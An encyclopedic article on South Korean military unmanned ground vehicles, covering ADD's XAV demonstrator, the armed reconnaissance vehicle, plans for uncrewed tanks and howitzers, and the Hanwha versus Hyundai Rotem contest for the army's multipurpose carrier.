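# Unmanned Ground Vehicles and Combat Robots of South Korea's Agency for Defense Development

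## The agency, its partners and its first ground robots

The Agency for Defense Development (ADD) is South Korea's state laboratory for weapons research. It works on missiles, artillery, tanks and sonar, and for about two decades it has also worked on unmanned ground vehicles (UGVs), meaning land vehicles with nobody aboard. A remote operator, the vehicle's own software, or both together may drive a UGV. South Korean companies have also built ground robots and offered them to the armed forces, so ADD's role in a given machine ranges from full control to none.

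In a brochure, the Agency for Defense Development (ADD, 2024) dates its founding to a presidential decree of 6 August 1970 and says the country could not make a single rifle at the time. In *자주국방의 첨병 ADD* ("ADD, Vanguard of Self-Reliant Defence"), Park Min-woo (2007), the agency's head of policy planning, put South Korean defence technology at about 70 per cent of the level of the advanced countries. He wrote that the agency had its headquarters in Daejeon and five test ranges, including one for vehicle mobility. The Ministry of National Defense's *2018 Defense White Paper* (2018) lists ADD as a government-funded institution. ADD receives this funding through the Defense Acquisition Program Administration (DAPA).

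DAPA, the buyer, opened on 1 January 2006 and took over work that eight bodies had shared, including the defence ministry, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and each of the services. According to its *Introduction*, DAPA equips the forces by either developing weapons or purchasing them. When it chooses development, ADD may lead the research, but ADD has no production lines, so a company builds the vehicles.

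For ground robots that company is usually Hanwha Aerospace or Hyundai Rotem. Older sources use other names for Hanwha. Shephard Media's *Unmanned tech to patrol DMZ* reported that Hanwha Techwin, formerly Samsung Techwin, showed two small wheeled robots of 250 and 350 kg at a Seoul arms fair in October 2015. Articles from around 2020 name Hanwha Defense, which merged into Hanwha Aerospace in November 2022. Hyundai Rotem makes the K2 tank and is developing its successor with ADD, according to Choi Ran's (2026) survey of the industry's unmanned systems, *땅·하늘·바다에도…사람 대신 무인체계가 등장하는 시대*. Both firms are ADD's contractors on some projects and sell their own designs to DAPA on others.

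### From prototype to production

A weapon that ADD develops goes through two main stages before production. In exploratory development, engineers build a prototype to find out whether the key technology works and suits military use. In system development, they design, build and test the version meant for production. The developer tests the machine against its specification at ADD's ranges, and the armed forces then run their own operational tests. DAPA signs a production contract only after those tests.

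ADD and its partners began exploratory development of an armed reconnaissance vehicle in October 2018 and had finished it by April 2021, according to Janes (2021). Aju Daily reported that system development began in November 2022 and was due to finish in September 2026. Even on schedule, almost eight years would pass between the start of work on the prototype and a design ready for production.

Engineers measure progress along this path with technology readiness levels, a nine-step scale that began at NASA. At level 1, a basic principle has been observed. At level 4 the components work together in a laboratory, at level 6 a prototype works in realistic surroundings, and at level 9 the finished system has worked successfully in actual use. A successful exploratory prototype is at about level 6, and system development has to take it through levels 7 and 8. Parts of the same vehicle can be at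 different levels. For example, a wheeled chassis may be fully mature while the software meant to steer it across a hillside has hardly been tested outside the laboratory.

DAPA can also skip most of this and buy something a company already has. It wants to cut what it calls the rapid acquisition period from twelve years in 2021 to five in 2027. Under this approach the company does more of the design work, and the forces test a finished product instead of specifying a new one. The process can still be slow. *Autonomous Unmanned Military Vehicles Coming Soon* (An, 2020) reported in October 2020 that Hanwha had offered a six-wheeled carrier for one of DAPA's rapid acquisition projects. Hanwha and Hyundai Rotem were still competing for the main order in April 2024, according to *South Korean military paves way for robotic vehicles in its ranks* (Arthur, 2024). Hanwha signed the production contract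 on 4 September 2026, according to *Korea's 1st unmanned military ground vehicle gets ready for battlefield* (Bahk, 2026).

The project to develop a four-legged counter-terrorism robot moved faster. DAPA launched it in August 2022 and announced a trial deployment two years later, according to The Korea Times' *Arms agency test-deploys multi-legged counter-terrorism robot* (2024). Army special forces and one forward division had six months to assess whether the robot was useful. Because the robot was new, the project was rapid prototyping rather than an off-the-shelf purchase. Daum's *Army deploys four-legged counterterrorism robot for test operations* names the Defense Rapid Acquisition Technology Research Institute as the project's leader. The institute is a branch of ADD, so the agency is involved in some of the fast projects as well as the slow ones.

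### Degrees of control

"Autonomous" is a loose word in reports on these vehicles, and it helps to separate four ways of driving one.

In remote driving, a person steers using camera images. None of the driving is automated, and the vehicle needs a constant radio link. In following, the vehicle takes the same route as a soldier or another vehicle ahead of it. Hanwha demonstrated this to Bahk in September 2026 with a vehicle that followed an employee walking around a test track. In waypoint driving, an operator marks points on a map and the vehicle drives from one to the next, avoiding obstacles. Route choice is the most demanding mode, because the vehicle receives only a destination and has to determine which ground it can cross.

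One machine may offer several of these. According to An, army trials of Hanwha's earlier four-wheeled carrier in 2019 included remote driving, following a soldier, moving to a target location, avoiding obstacles and returning unaided after losing its link. Such a trial establishes that each function exists, but not how rough the ground was or how often an operator had to step in.

ADD designed its first armed robot to drive itself to a position but leave every decision to fire to a person.

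### The XAV

That robot was the XAV (eXperimental Autonomous Vehicle), which ADD showed to the public at Changwon, in the south-east, in June 2006. DefenceTalk's *Unmanned Military Surveillance Vehicle to Debut by 2012* (2006) reprints the government news service's report from that week. Choi Chang-gon, who ran the project, told reporters that ADD was working on separate versions for reconnaissance and light combat. An operator could drive the vehicle by remote control, or it could navigate by itself using satellite positioning and avoid objects. It carried a 5.56-mm machine gun and fired only on a controller's command. ADD was to develop it jointly with the Ministry of Information and Communication from September, on a budget of about $35 million, and the forces were to have it by 2012.

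A year later, ADD team leader Park Yong-woon gave a conflicting account in *국방로봇* ("Defence Robots") (2007). Park described the XAV as a completed preliminary study meant to show that the technology was possible. The two ministries' joint project was a different machine, which ADD called the dog-horse robot. The XAV had room for a driver, who could drive it to the start of a mission and then get out. The dog-horse robot had no room for a driver, and in mid-2007 it was still in detailed design.

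The $35 million was probably for the dog-horse robot too. In September 2005 DefenceTalk reported a request for 33.4 billion won, spread over 2006 to 2011, for a horse-like military robot. At the mid-2006 exchange rate, that is almost exactly $35 million. The news service most likely merged two projects that Choi had presented on the same day. Park was writing about his own field and had more room to explain, so his version deserves more trust.

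The XAV was quite thorough as a demonstrator. ADD built three vehicles, one for surveillance and target-finding, one for autonomous driving and one for light combat. The surveillance vehicle sent video at about three megabits per second to a remote station, where the operator saw a single view combined from three front cameras. A soldier standing nearby could use a smaller control unit instead. Park Yong-woon reported that the team confirmed during the programme that remote driving, following, autonomous driving and emergency braking worked.

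*Development of a Real-Time Collision Avoidance Algorithm for eXperimental Autonomous Vehicle* describes the vehicle's obstacle avoidance method, which uses imaginary forces. The planned path attracts the vehicle and every obstacle repels it. Software combines these forces and converts the result into a corrected steering angle, a corrected speed or an emergency stop. The engineers ran this on the real vehicle and judged it practical. The method needs little computation, which mattered in 2006, but a well-known weakness is that the forces can cancel out in a dead end and leave the vehicle stuck. It also cannot tell tall grass from a rock unless another part of the system has already done so.

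ADD's engineers wrote in *Implementation of Autonomous Navigation based on the Open Architecture*, a 2007 paper on the XAV's software, that people broadly agreed on the need for military robots but doubted that robots could replace soldiers in heavy fighting. They attributed this doubt to the difficulty of autonomy. Their answer was a common software framework, so that later vehicles could reuse the XAV's functions and add better ones.

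Later events are harder to trace, partly because the official dates never agreed. Besides the 2012 date, a news story reposted in the blogger jwbats's *Military Unveils Unmanned Robotic Vehicles* (2006) quotes Choi as saying that ADD would upgrade the vehicles between 2013 and 2020, before deployment. In August 2006 an official outlined a 15-year army plan for combat robots, led by ADD and beginning with portable scouts and mine detectors by 2010, according to DefenceTalk's *mobile reconnaissance robots to debut by 2010*. By November the army was planning to introduce XAVs for light and heavy combat by 2025, according to a Korea Times story excerpted in The Kurzweil Library's *High-Tech Military in Due Course* (2006). "XAV" seems by then to have become a name for any future fighting robot.

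Park Yong-woon forecast portable scout robots by about 2012 or 2013, the technology for an infantry combat robot by the middle of the decade, and heavy combat robots in use around 2020, provided in each case that the forces asked for them. The forces mostly did not ask. *국방 무인‧로봇 핵심 기술동향 및 획득전략* (2014), a review from the state electronics institute ETRI, explains that the services had no settled idea of how they would use robots and that the technology was too immature, so planners left unmanned systems out of their requirements and treated them as a long-term goal. *Research and Development Status of Dog-Horse Robot* (Park and Chae, 2008) also describes "severe problems or hard trade-offs" in getting the dog-horse robot to do what it was supposed to do.

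So the XAV almost certainly never entered service. The evidence is indirect, and the best of it concerns another robot altogether.

### The first robot in production

In July 2026 Hanwha was mass-producing a robot that finds and removes explosives. Kim Dong-ho (2026), in *정찰·수송·폭발물 제거 '무인화'… 한화, 육군 넘어 글로벌 조준*, called it the first Korean-made military robot to enter service with the country's forces. If that is right, nothing ADD demonstrated in 2006 entered service earlier. The article is a profile of Hanwha in a series on the defence industry's rising stars, and such profiles tend to favour claims of being first. But the claim is at least plausible, because the legged robot of 2024 had been deployed only on trial and the infantry carrier was still awaiting its production contract.

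An operator drives the machine remotely to detect and mark mines and improvised bombs, support mobile units in towns and mountains, and help clear mines in the Demilitarized Zone, the strip that separates the two Koreas. It was in system development by October 2020, according to An, roughly six years before mass production.

It is less certain whether ADD worked on the explosive-disposal robot. Neither Kim nor An mentions ADD's involvement. An's omission is some evidence that ADD had no part, because the same article names ADD as the supervisor of a tunnel-exploring robot. The explosive-disposal robot looks like a DAPA programme that Hanwha carried out, though ADD may have contributed research or testing that neither writer reported.

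### Why South Korea wants them

South Korea conscripts its young men, and there are fewer of them each year. According to defence ministry figures from the summer of 2025, the active forces had shrunk to about 450,000, from about 560,000 in 2019. The number of 20-year-old men fell by roughly 30 per cent over the same period, to about 230,000. Choi Ran attributes the defence industry's hurry to develop unmanned systems to this decline. *Südkoreas Armee*, an article in the magazine of the German reservists' association (Reservistenverband), likewise describes forces that hope to make up for a shortage of soldiers mainly with technology.

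The consultancy GlobalData sees the decision to field UGVs in large numbers as more a response to falling recruitment than an attempt to close a technology gap, according to *South Korea UGV push more manpower move than tech gap fix* (Singsit, 2026). The history supports only part of this reading of the government's motives. Park Yong-woon listed five reasons for military robots in 2007, and a shortage of conscripts was not one of them. His first was that sending crews to the front line had become unrealistic because no armoured vehicle could survive guided weapons striking from above. His second was cost, as the price of a tank in the advanced countries was approaching 10 billion won, much of it spent on protecting the crew. The others were networked warfare, maturing technology and other governments' spending on robots. The army still cites danger as a reason, and *Robots first, soldiers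 follow* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that it plans to send drones and robots ahead of the infantry to reduce soldiers' exposure.

The two motives require different machines. A remotely driven vehicle keeps its driver out of the line of fire but still occupies that soldier, so it does little to relieve a shortage of troops. It saves labour only if one person can supervise several vehicles, which requires the vehicles to do most of their own driving.

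## The armed reconnaissance vehicle and plans for mixed armoured units

The armed six-wheeled vehicle that ADD began developing in October 2018 serves the older of those two motives, keeping soldiers out of danger. It is designed to drive ahead of tanks and infantry carriers and look for the enemy, work in which scouts are often the first to come under fire. DAPA official Won Ho-joon, speaking for the project in 2021, promised fewer losses and more capable armoured units. A colleague, Kim Tae-gon, repeated the promise in 2022, but neither said the units would need fewer soldiers.

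English-language reports call the machine the Unmanned Surveillance Vehicle or the unmanned search vehicle, a literal translation of its Korean name, 무인수색차량. *South Korea to begin full-scale development of 6×6 Unmanned Surveillance Vehicle* (Dominguez and Rovery, 2021) reports that mechanised infantry divisions and armoured brigades will use it to scout and patrol, particularly in hazardous areas.

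ADD led the exploratory development, working with research institutes and several companies. Hanwha built the vehicle and integrated its communications and surveillance systems, according to EDR Magazine's *Unmanned Surveillance Vehicle set for full-scale development in South Korea* (2021). Aju Daily reported in April 2021 that DAPA credited ADD with the technology that lets the vehicle drive itself on mountain roads. ADD therefore had a much larger role in this vehicle than in the infantry carrier that DAPA bought from Hanwha in 2026.

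### Trials of the prototype

The final trials ran from December 2020 to February 2021. According to Yang's *Hanwha Defense Develops 'Unmanned Reconnaissance Vehicle' to Lead Ahead of Soldiers*, they covered more than 60 items, including performance, suitability for military use and what the design would need to become a weapon. DAPA said afterwards that the project had achieved autonomous driving on unpaved roads, detection of several targets by day and night, and precise tracking of a single target. Detection software searches the whole picture for possible targets, while tracking software keeps one chosen target in view as it or the vehicle moves, which is what a gunner needs.

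In March 2021 the vehicle's self-driving, obstacle detection and avoidance, and surveillance functions reached technology readiness level 6, meaning that a prototype had worked in realistic surroundings. A Hanwha spokesperson said that level 6 was the key condition for starting system development, but also that the vehicle had "met key operational requirements sufficiently to be deployed in the military". The two statements are hard to reconcile, since a vehicle fit for deployment would not have needed almost four more years of development. The trials probably showed that the army's requirements were within reach.

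DAPA mentioned the vehicle driving itself only on unpaved and mountain roads. Hanwha's spokesperson listed tactical roads, unpaved roads and off-road terrain, but was describing how the vehicle could "remotely lead" mechanised units. A dirt road is far easier for software than an open hillside, because it has edges to follow and earlier traffic has shown that the ground will bear a vehicle. The level 6 rating for self-driving is therefore good evidence that the vehicle can drive itself on tracks, but only weak evidence that it can do so across country. Press accounts of the trials do not give distances, speeds or how often an operator had to take over.

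### How it is meant to work

The reconnaissance vehicle will work with a separate command vehicle. It can follow the command vehicle, drive along a set route, or take steering commands from an operator. On a set route, it can detect obstacles and either stop or go round them. If it loses its radio link, it can return by itself or continue on a planned route.

The vehicle has a series hybrid power system, in which an engine runs a generator that charges batteries. Because the engine does not turn the wheels directly, the vehicle can creep forward on battery power with the engine off. DAPA chose this system because it is quiet, and Yang reported that it should greatly improve scouting at night. A purely electric vehicle would be just as quiet, but it would be poorly suited to scouting for fast-moving armoured units because it would have to return to a charger.

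Hanwha also developed the remote weapon station, a camera-equipped gun mount that an operator aims and fires from a distance. It carries a machine gun, which can threaten infantry and light vehicles but not tanks.

These functions suggest a mission in which the vehicle follows its command vehicle to the edge of contested ground, then drives ahead on battery power, by remote control or along a route. It would stop where it has a view, and its software would detect movement and mark possible targets. The operator would pick one for the vehicle to track and decide whether to fire, report it or guide other weapons onto it. If the vehicle lost its link to the operator, it could still drive but could not fire, because a person has to approve every shot.

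DAPA divided the work into two blocks. Block I, in development since 2022, covers quiet remote driving, automatic watching and tracking, and surveillance and shooting while the vehicle drives itself. Shooting on the move is the hardest of these, because the weapon station has to cancel out the motion of a vehicle that no one aboard is steering. Block II will add equipment such as a mine detector and drones that relay radio signals. In a mountainous country like South Korea, a ridge between the two vehicles can block their radio link, and a drone above the ridge could keep them connected.

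In 2021 Hanwha described mine detectors and relay drones as equipment that users could easily fit to the vehicle, but a year later DAPA put them in the second block. The first vehicles to enter service will presumably lack them, so they will have to stay within radio range of the command vehicle or rely on their planned routes.

### System development

As of April 2021, DAPA planned to start system development in the second half of 2022 and production and deployment in 2027. System development began on schedule in November 2022 with the Block I project, again under ADD's supervision. Aju Daily reported that month that the developers planned to collect training data during this stage and gradually expand the use of artificial intelligence.

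Reports differ on the price. Aju Daily gave it as 28.4 billion won, or $91 million, while DefenseMirror's *S.Korea's DAPA to Create Military Robots, Unmanned Search Vehicles* (2022), citing DAPA, gave 128.4 billion won, or $90.5 million. Aju Daily almost certainly dropped a digit, because its figures imply an exchange rate of about 312 won to the dollar, while DefenseMirror's imply about 1,420, which was close to the rate at the time. DefenseMirror also placed the project under the "National Institutes of Technology", which looks like a mistranslation of ADD's Korean name.

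The planned end date, September 2026, has passed. In July 2026 Park Byung-ho, who heads the Hanwha business unit responsible for the vehicle, listed it among the company's ongoing development and fielding projects, according to Kim Dong-ho. Hanwha then exhibited the vehicle in Seoul on 26 August, as Choi Ran reported from the show. Neither event showed how the vehicle had performed in its tests. As of early December 2026, neither DAPA nor ADD appears to have announced that system development was complete, that the vehicle had passed its tests, or that the schedule had slipped.

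This silence is slight evidence of a delay. DAPA announced the end of exploratory development one day after it finished on 21 April 2021, and completing the design of the country's first uncrewed vehicle for armoured units would be bigger news. But DAPA may be waiting for a formal verdict from the forces before announcing anything.

Fielding the armed reconnaissance vehicle in 2027 looks doubtful. DAPA still has to sign a production contract, and Hanwha has to build the vehicles. Hanwha's infantry carrier was already a finished product when DAPA chose it in July 2026, and its first deliveries will not come until 2027. For the reconnaissance vehicle to arrive in the same year, its tests would have to be over already and the contract signed within months.

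### Converting the tanks already in service

The reconnaissance vehicle and its command vehicle are a small example of manned-unmanned teaming, in which people in crewed vehicles direct uncrewed ones in the same unit. South Korea's larger plans extend this to tanks and artillery, and the first step was to find out whether existing tanks and artillery could operate without crews.

In August 2020 an ADD official told Janes about a programme to develop unmanned technologies for the K1 tank and Hanwha's K9 self-propelled howitzer. Dae Young Kim's *South Korea to develop unmanned technologies for K1 MBT and K9 SPHs* reported that ADD had budgeted 7.38 billion won for the programme and expected a study to be completed by November 2024. The K1 is an older tank, and South Korea built more than 1,000 of them between 1984 and the mid-1990s.

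Some of the research, including work on a common remote-control architecture, remote driving and autonomous navigation, would apply to any vehicle. The rest depended on how each weapon is used. A tank crew aims directly at moving targets, so an uncrewed tank needs a way to aim at and follow them from a distance. A howitzer usually fires at map coordinates from a prepared position, so the researchers wanted the K9 to deploy, shed heat and prepare to fire automatically.

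A 2016 concept study from the Korea Institute of Military Science and Technology had already outlined an uncrewed K1. The design added all-round cameras and a remote weapon station to the turret roof, remote fire control inside, and a carousel to reload the main gun, which a crew member loads by hand in the standard K1.

Hyundai Rotem announced on 31 December 2020 that it had won two contracts worth about 15.2 billion won together. The first was to develop common remote-control and driving technology for tanks, armoured vehicles and self-propelled guns, and the second was to apply it to the K1 tank. Both were due by 2024. The customer was the Defense Industry Technology Support Center, which Lee's *Hyundai Rotem to Develop Remote Unmanned Military Armored Vehicles and Self-Propelled Artillery* describes as affiliated with ADD and Dae Young Kim's *Hyundai Rotem aims to roll out unmanned K1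 MBT testbed by 2024* calls ADD's centre. ADD therefore commissioned the work and Hyundai Rotem did the engineering, whereas ADD developed some of the reconnaissance vehicle's central technology itself.

The first contract is probably the one Yang reported in October 2020. That project was worth 7.4 billion won, almost exactly ADD's budget from August, and Yang named the electronics and missile company LIG Nex1 as a winner alongside Hyundai Rotem. The project included external remote controls, all-round vision and an automatic return if the link failed. If so, about 7.8 billion won was left for the K1. That is a small sum for changing how a tank is driven, aimed and loaded, and suggests a test vehicle rather than a design for production. System development alone for ADD's reconnaissance vehicle received more than eight times as much as both contracts combined.

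Hyundai Rotem argued that a common set of controls, once proven on the K1, would cut the cost and time of converting other vehicles. A crew could drive a converted tank normally in peacetime and get out before the most dangerous tasks. It is unclear whether a K1 has yet driven or fired without a crew under these contracts. In 2026, Hyundai Rotem still described uncrewed tanks as something it was preparing for.

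### The successor to the K2

Those uncrewed tanks are part of Hyundai Rotem's plan for the K2's successor, which it is working on with ADD and the Korea Research Institute for Defense Technology Planning and Advancement. According to Choi Ran's September survey, the company is preparing for two kinds of operation. In one, a tank's crew flies drones carried by the tank. In the other, a crewed tank controls multipurpose UGVs, legged robots and uncrewed tanks at the same time.

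Adding a drone is a modest extension of what a tank does now. It lets the crew see beyond the next hill, and losing it costs little. The second plan turns the tank into a command post for a mixed unit, whose parts are at very different stages. According to *KADEX 2024* (Majumdar, 2024), Hyundai Rotem delivered four legged robots to the army for testing in August 2024. Hanwha, not Hyundai Rotem, holds the production contract for the multipurpose UGV, and the uncrewed tank is the least certain part of the plan.

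Hyundai Rotem vice president Kim Myeong-geun told a forum in October 2026 that the company wanted to add more sensors and to use artificial intelligence in command and fire control. Kim Myeong-geun expected system development of the new tank in the early to mid-2030s (Kim Bo-kyoung, 2026, *Defense companies accelerate developing systems integrating manned, unmanned weapons*). System development of the much simpler reconnaissance vehicle was to take almost four years, with production still to follow, so the tank is unlikely to reach army units before the second half of the 2030s.

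### Hanwha's roadmap

Hanwha published an earlier set of dates on 17 September 2026. According to *한화, K9·천무 무인화 추진…2030년 UGV 풀라인업 구축* (Choi Ran, 2026), the company wants optionally crewed versions of three existing or planned weapons by 2029 and six common UGV platforms by 2030. Soldiers can either ride in an optionally crewed vehicle or operate it from elsewhere. The table compares these targets with what Hanwha already had in 2026.

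| Vehicle | Hanwha's target | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Small UGVs, under 10 tonnes | 2030 | Arion-SMET infantry carrier under production contract |
| Medium tracked combat UGV, under 20 tonnes | 2030 | Hanwha developing a medium tracked UGV with Milrem, a UGV maker, under a 2025 memorandum |
| Heavy combat UGV, about 30 tonnes | 2030 | Development started |
| K9 howitzer, optionally crewed | 2029 | Crewed version with an automated turret due for completion in 2026 |
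| Chunmoo rocket launcher, optionally crewed | 2029 | Crewed version in production |
| K-NIFV infantry fighting vehicle, optionally crewed | 2029 | Crewed vehicle on show since October 2025 |

The K-NIFV is Hanwha's candidate for an army requirement. Petrov (2025), in *ADEX 2025*, describes it as a Korean version of the Redback, which Hanwha is building for Australia. The infantry carrier is the only uncrewed vehicle in the table that the forces have ordered.

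Hanwha's plans for the rest are also changing quickly. In late July the company aimed to have a full range of small, medium and large UGVs by 2028, and planned a 25-tonne heavy vehicle with the armament of a tank. Seven weeks later it gave 2030 as the date for the full range and 30 tonnes as the weight of the heavy vehicle. The two announcements may define a full range differently, but the weight increase shows that the heavy vehicle's design is at an early stage.

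Hanwha undertook only to have the conversion technology by 2029. The howitzer itself is due later, according to Heo Man-jung, who runs the company's artillery business. The K9A3, a new version with a range of 80 km, is to enter service in the mid-2030s with artificial intelligence and self-driving, "ultimately enabling unmanned operation". The K9A2 that precedes it loads its ammunition automatically and needs a crew of three or fewer. That automation also makes an uncrewed gun easier to build, so the howitzer is probably the most credible of the three conversions. Its task is also easier than a tank's because it can fight from well behind the front.

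Two less ambitious Hanwha projects are further along than most of the roadmap. According to Kim Dong-ho, the company is developing a combat engineering vehicle that works with scout drones to clear explosives, and a vehicle that uses drones and legged robots to help detect chemical, biological and nuclear contamination. In each case a crew sends a few machines to do one dangerous job, so the software has much less to do than in a battle between armoured units.

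### Directing a mixed unit

A tank commander could not realistically control several uncrewed vehicles directly while also commanding a tank in combat. Choi Ran notes the same difficulty for a pilot controlling several combat drones, and says aircraft makers therefore want software that can act as a virtual pilot. If each uncrewed vehicle needs its own operator, a mixed unit will need more room for operators than a tank has. The reconnaissance vehicle avoids this problem because it has a separate command vehicle. The K2's successor could direct several vehicles only if they did most of the driving and observation on their own.

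The vehicles must also be able to exchange commands. Hyundai Rotem's tank will have to direct the army's multipurpose UGVs, which Hanwha will supply. Neither company has much commercial reason to make its vehicles work with its rival's. ADD is working on the tank and DAPA is paying for the UGVs, so the two agencies are best placed to impose a common standard.

Park Mae-hun, who heads Hanwha's research on manned-unmanned teaming, told Bahk that there was "little reason to use these uncrewed systems" if the forces operated as they had before. Park wants the military to try out new tactics in combat experiments and rapid demonstration programmes. Hanwha sells the equipment and so has an interest in more trials, but a lack of new tactics did help hold back earlier robots. On 28 August 2026 the army inaugurated a Drone and Robot Tactical Demonstration Unit at Icheon, south-east of Seoul, where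 it can begin such experiments years before the new tank exists.

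## The multipurpose vehicle for infantry: Hanwha against Hyundai Rotem

The infantry will have an uncrewed vehicle to experiment with long before armoured units get their new tank. This two-tonne electric carrier, in a class DAPA calls the multipurpose vehicle, can keep watch, haul supplies, bring back wounded soldiers and give fire support with a machine gun. Hanwha's Arion-SMET won the order over Hyundai Rotem's HR-Sherpa in July 2026, after a contest of more than two years that stalled over how to score six tests. ADD helped both companies early on but did not run the purchase.

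### ADD's part

Both companies brought prototypes to a Seoul arms fair in October 2019. Nair reported in *ADEX 2019* (2019) that ADD had supported the development of both and tested them in conditions meant to simulate work with infantry units, but did not specify whether the support was money, technology or the use of a test range. Hanwha's prototype had four wheels, weighed 940 kg, carried 160 kg and had a top speed of 20 km/h. Hyundai Rotem's had six wheels and was larger and heavier.

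Hanwha's vehicle began in 2016 as a civil-military cooperation project, part of a government scheme for technology with both military and civilian uses. ADD's branch for such projects, the Institute of Civil-Military Technology Cooperation, probably administered it, since a 2018 call for proposals required applicants to register on the institute's website (민군협력진흥원, 2018). But the call, issued two years into development, does not mention the vehicle, and press accounts of the vehicle do not mention the institute. Even if the institute ran the project, Hanwha developed the vehicle.

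DAPA was in charge from 2020. It chose the company for the first army trial, took delivery of the test vehicles and later wrote the tender.

### Trials in Korea and Hawaii

In November 2020 DAPA selected Hyundai Rotem for a 4 billion won rapid acquisition project that the company had proposed to the army. Hyundai Rotem delivered two vehicles based on the HR-Sherpa in July 2021 for six months of army trials, according to Dominguez and Kim's *Hyundai Rotem delivers two MPUGVs for RoKA trials*. Each vehicle had a remote weapon station, day and night cameras, and a loading box for a casualty or more than 200 kg of cargo. The HR-Sherpa could reach 30 km/h, Aju News reported.

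Hyundai Rotem reported the trial results itself in January 2022. It said the trials had confirmed the vehicles' value for surveillance and reconnaissance on varied terrain, and that the vehicles had driven themselves along set routes and followed a leader. Shukla reports in *Hyundai Rotem delivers MPUGVs to RoK Army* that some of the work took place along the Demilitarized Zone. The company did not give distances, breakdown rates or how often an operator had to step in. Still, six months with soldiers is a harder test than a demonstration, and the army took over both vehicles afterwards.

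Hanwha signed an agreement with the army's 5th Infantry Division in September 2021 for its own trial, which began the following month with a new six-wheeled prototype. DAPA's specifications gave this vehicle a speed of 40 km/h on roads and 20 km/h across country, a range of 100 km and a payload of 500 kg, according to Dominguez and Cazalet in *Hanwha Defense's I-MPUGV prototype begins trials with South Korean army*. The division was to test remote driving, driving by satellite positioning, and the weapon station. If the vehicle lost its radio link, it would try to reconnect for one minute and then return to its starting point, as Woo reported in *Hanwha Defense Begins Military Trial Operation of Intelligent Multipurpose Unmanned Vehicle*. Hanwha does not seem to have published even a general summary like Hyundai Rotem's.

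In December 2023 the US military evaluated the Arion-SMET in Hawaii under Foreign Comparative Testing, a Pentagon programme that tests allies' equipment for possible purchase. Arthur called it the first Korean UGV to be evaluated this way. No results appear to be public, and there is no sign of an American order. Hanwha used feedback from the trials in its third-generation model, the version South Korea chose in 2026.

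Hyundai Rotem's strongest credential was time in the field. A spokesperson told Arthur in 2024 that its UGV was the only one to have operated for more than two years on varied Korean terrain, which may well be true. A photo caption in The Korea Herald, credited to Hyundai Rotem, described the HR-Sherpa as the only vehicle in its class that South Korean troops had tried in real conditions. That is wrong, because soldiers had tried Hanwha's vehicles in 2019 and 2021.

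### The scoring dispute

DAPA opened the main tender in April 2024 with a budget of 49.63 billion won and an unspecified number of vehicles, and expected production to run until December 2026. The Army Test and Evaluation Group tried both vehicles from September 2024 to February 2025 and judged both suitable for combat use, according to Asia Economy's *Hanwha's Arionsmet Successfully Completes Army Multipurpose Unmanned Vehicle Performance Verification Evaluation Independently* (2026). DAPA then had to rank the two, and it had decided to give performance more weight than price.

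The ranking depended partly on six measures of maximum performance, including top speed, range, payload and remote-control distance. Each company's written proposal gave figures from its own tests. BizHanKook's *Will this become the next KDDX project?*, which compares the affair to a stalled destroyer programme, reports that the companies chose the testing bodies and that conditions differed. Asia Economy, relying on a Hanwha announcement, instead reports that DAPA designated the testing institute and prescribed the procedure.

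At the end of March 2025, DAPA told the bidders that it would test the actual vehicles and use either the test result or the figure in the proposal, whichever was worse. Hyundai Rotem wanted the test result to count even if it was better than the proposed figure, while Hanwha wanted the proposed figure to be the upper limit.

The choice of rule could decide the winner. Suppose one company promised 40 km/h and its vehicle reached 60, while its rival promised 50 and reached 50. The rival would lead 50 to 40 under DAPA's rule, but the first company would lead 60 to 50 under Hyundai Rotem's.

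The limit is reasonable in that a company allowed to improve on its proposal after the deadline is in effect bidding twice. It might also tune a vehicle for the test in ways that production models would not match. But Hyundai Rotem made a good argument that figures from different tracks and conditions were not comparable. A company that had tested on harder ground would be held to a low figure, however well its vehicle did alongside its rival. BizHanKook adds that DAPA's regulations call for testing the real item where a prototype exists, and that the request for proposals had not explained how DAPA would verify or score maximum performance.

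DAPA also asked both companies to accept its method, which they had only just learned about, and to promise not to complain or sue over it later.

Hyundai Rotem formally objected in April 2025. DAPA kept to its rule at first but later gave way, and Hanwha eventually agreed to the change. According to NewsTomato's *(단독)'2년 지연' 다목적 무인차량, 수차례 이의제기 끝 가격투찰 완료* (2026), Hyundai Rotem then demanded to know whether Hanwha had updated its vehicles, wanted DAPA to compare remote-control range beyond the distance the army required, and sought changes to the criteria for some of the six items. NewsTomato blames these repeated objections for the delay.

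Hanwha submitted two vehicles for evaluation, then took one away and kept it for more than a year. Choi Ran's *한화에어로 vs 현대로템...다목적무인차량 사업자 7월말 선정* (2026) reports Hyundai Rotem's argument that Hanwha could have improved the vehicle in that time, so the test could no longer be fair. Hanwha replied that it had needed the vehicle for outside events and had not tampered with it. DAPA had civilian experts inspect the equipment, and Hanwha announced that they found no changes. Hyundai Rotem still stayed away when the tests began on 3 March 2026, and Hanwha completed them alone.

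That month DAPA's head, Lee Yong-chul, said the agency would consider penalties for companies that deliberately delayed a project. He said this would need a change in the law, and DAPA imposed no penalty in this case. Hyundai Rotem agreed in early April to take part after all, and both companies submitted their prices on 24 June.

DAPA bears most of the blame for starting the dispute, because it left a decisive rule out of its tender and announced it after the army had finished testing. It also conceded the main point, which suggests that Hyundai Rotem's first objection had merit. The later delay is harder to defend, because by March 2026 DAPA had agreed to count the live results, compare longer control ranges and inspect the vehicles. Hyundai Rotem could fairly complain that a rival had kept a test vehicle for a year, but it had no obvious reason to keep its own vehicle out of the tests.

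### The order and the 2027 budget

A DAPA committee chose the Arion-SMET on 16 July 2026. The plan was to deploy it with the army and Marine Corps in 2027 and 2028, according to Lee Seung-yong's *1년 표류 끝···한화에어로 軍 무인차 사업자 선정* (2026). DAPA had hoped to choose a supplier in the first half of 2025, so the decision came a little over a year late. Deliveries are up to two years behind the original schedule, which is probably why some reports give a one-year delay and others two.

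Hanwha says it won on technical and performance evaluations. DAPA does not appear to have published the scores, so it is unclear how close the result was or whether the rule change affected it. Any advantage Hyundai Rotem gained from the change was not enough for it to win.

Hyundai Rotem is also trying to sell the HR-Sherpa abroad. In 2026 it unveiled an anti-drone version aimed at the Middle East, as BizHanKook reported in *Hyundai Rotem Unveils Korea's First 'Anti-Drone Unmanned Vehicle'* (2026).

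Hanwha signed the production contract on 4 September. Three days later, Kim Yun-ho (2026) reported in *"수출 정조준"… K방산, 홀대에도 국내 무인전력 수주경쟁* that the budget included only 3 per cent of the money DAPA had requested for the vehicle. This referred to the government's draft budget for 2027. DAPA had asked for 8.8 billion won for that year, less than a fifth of the programme's total budget, and the draft contained 350 million, which is closer to 4 per cent.

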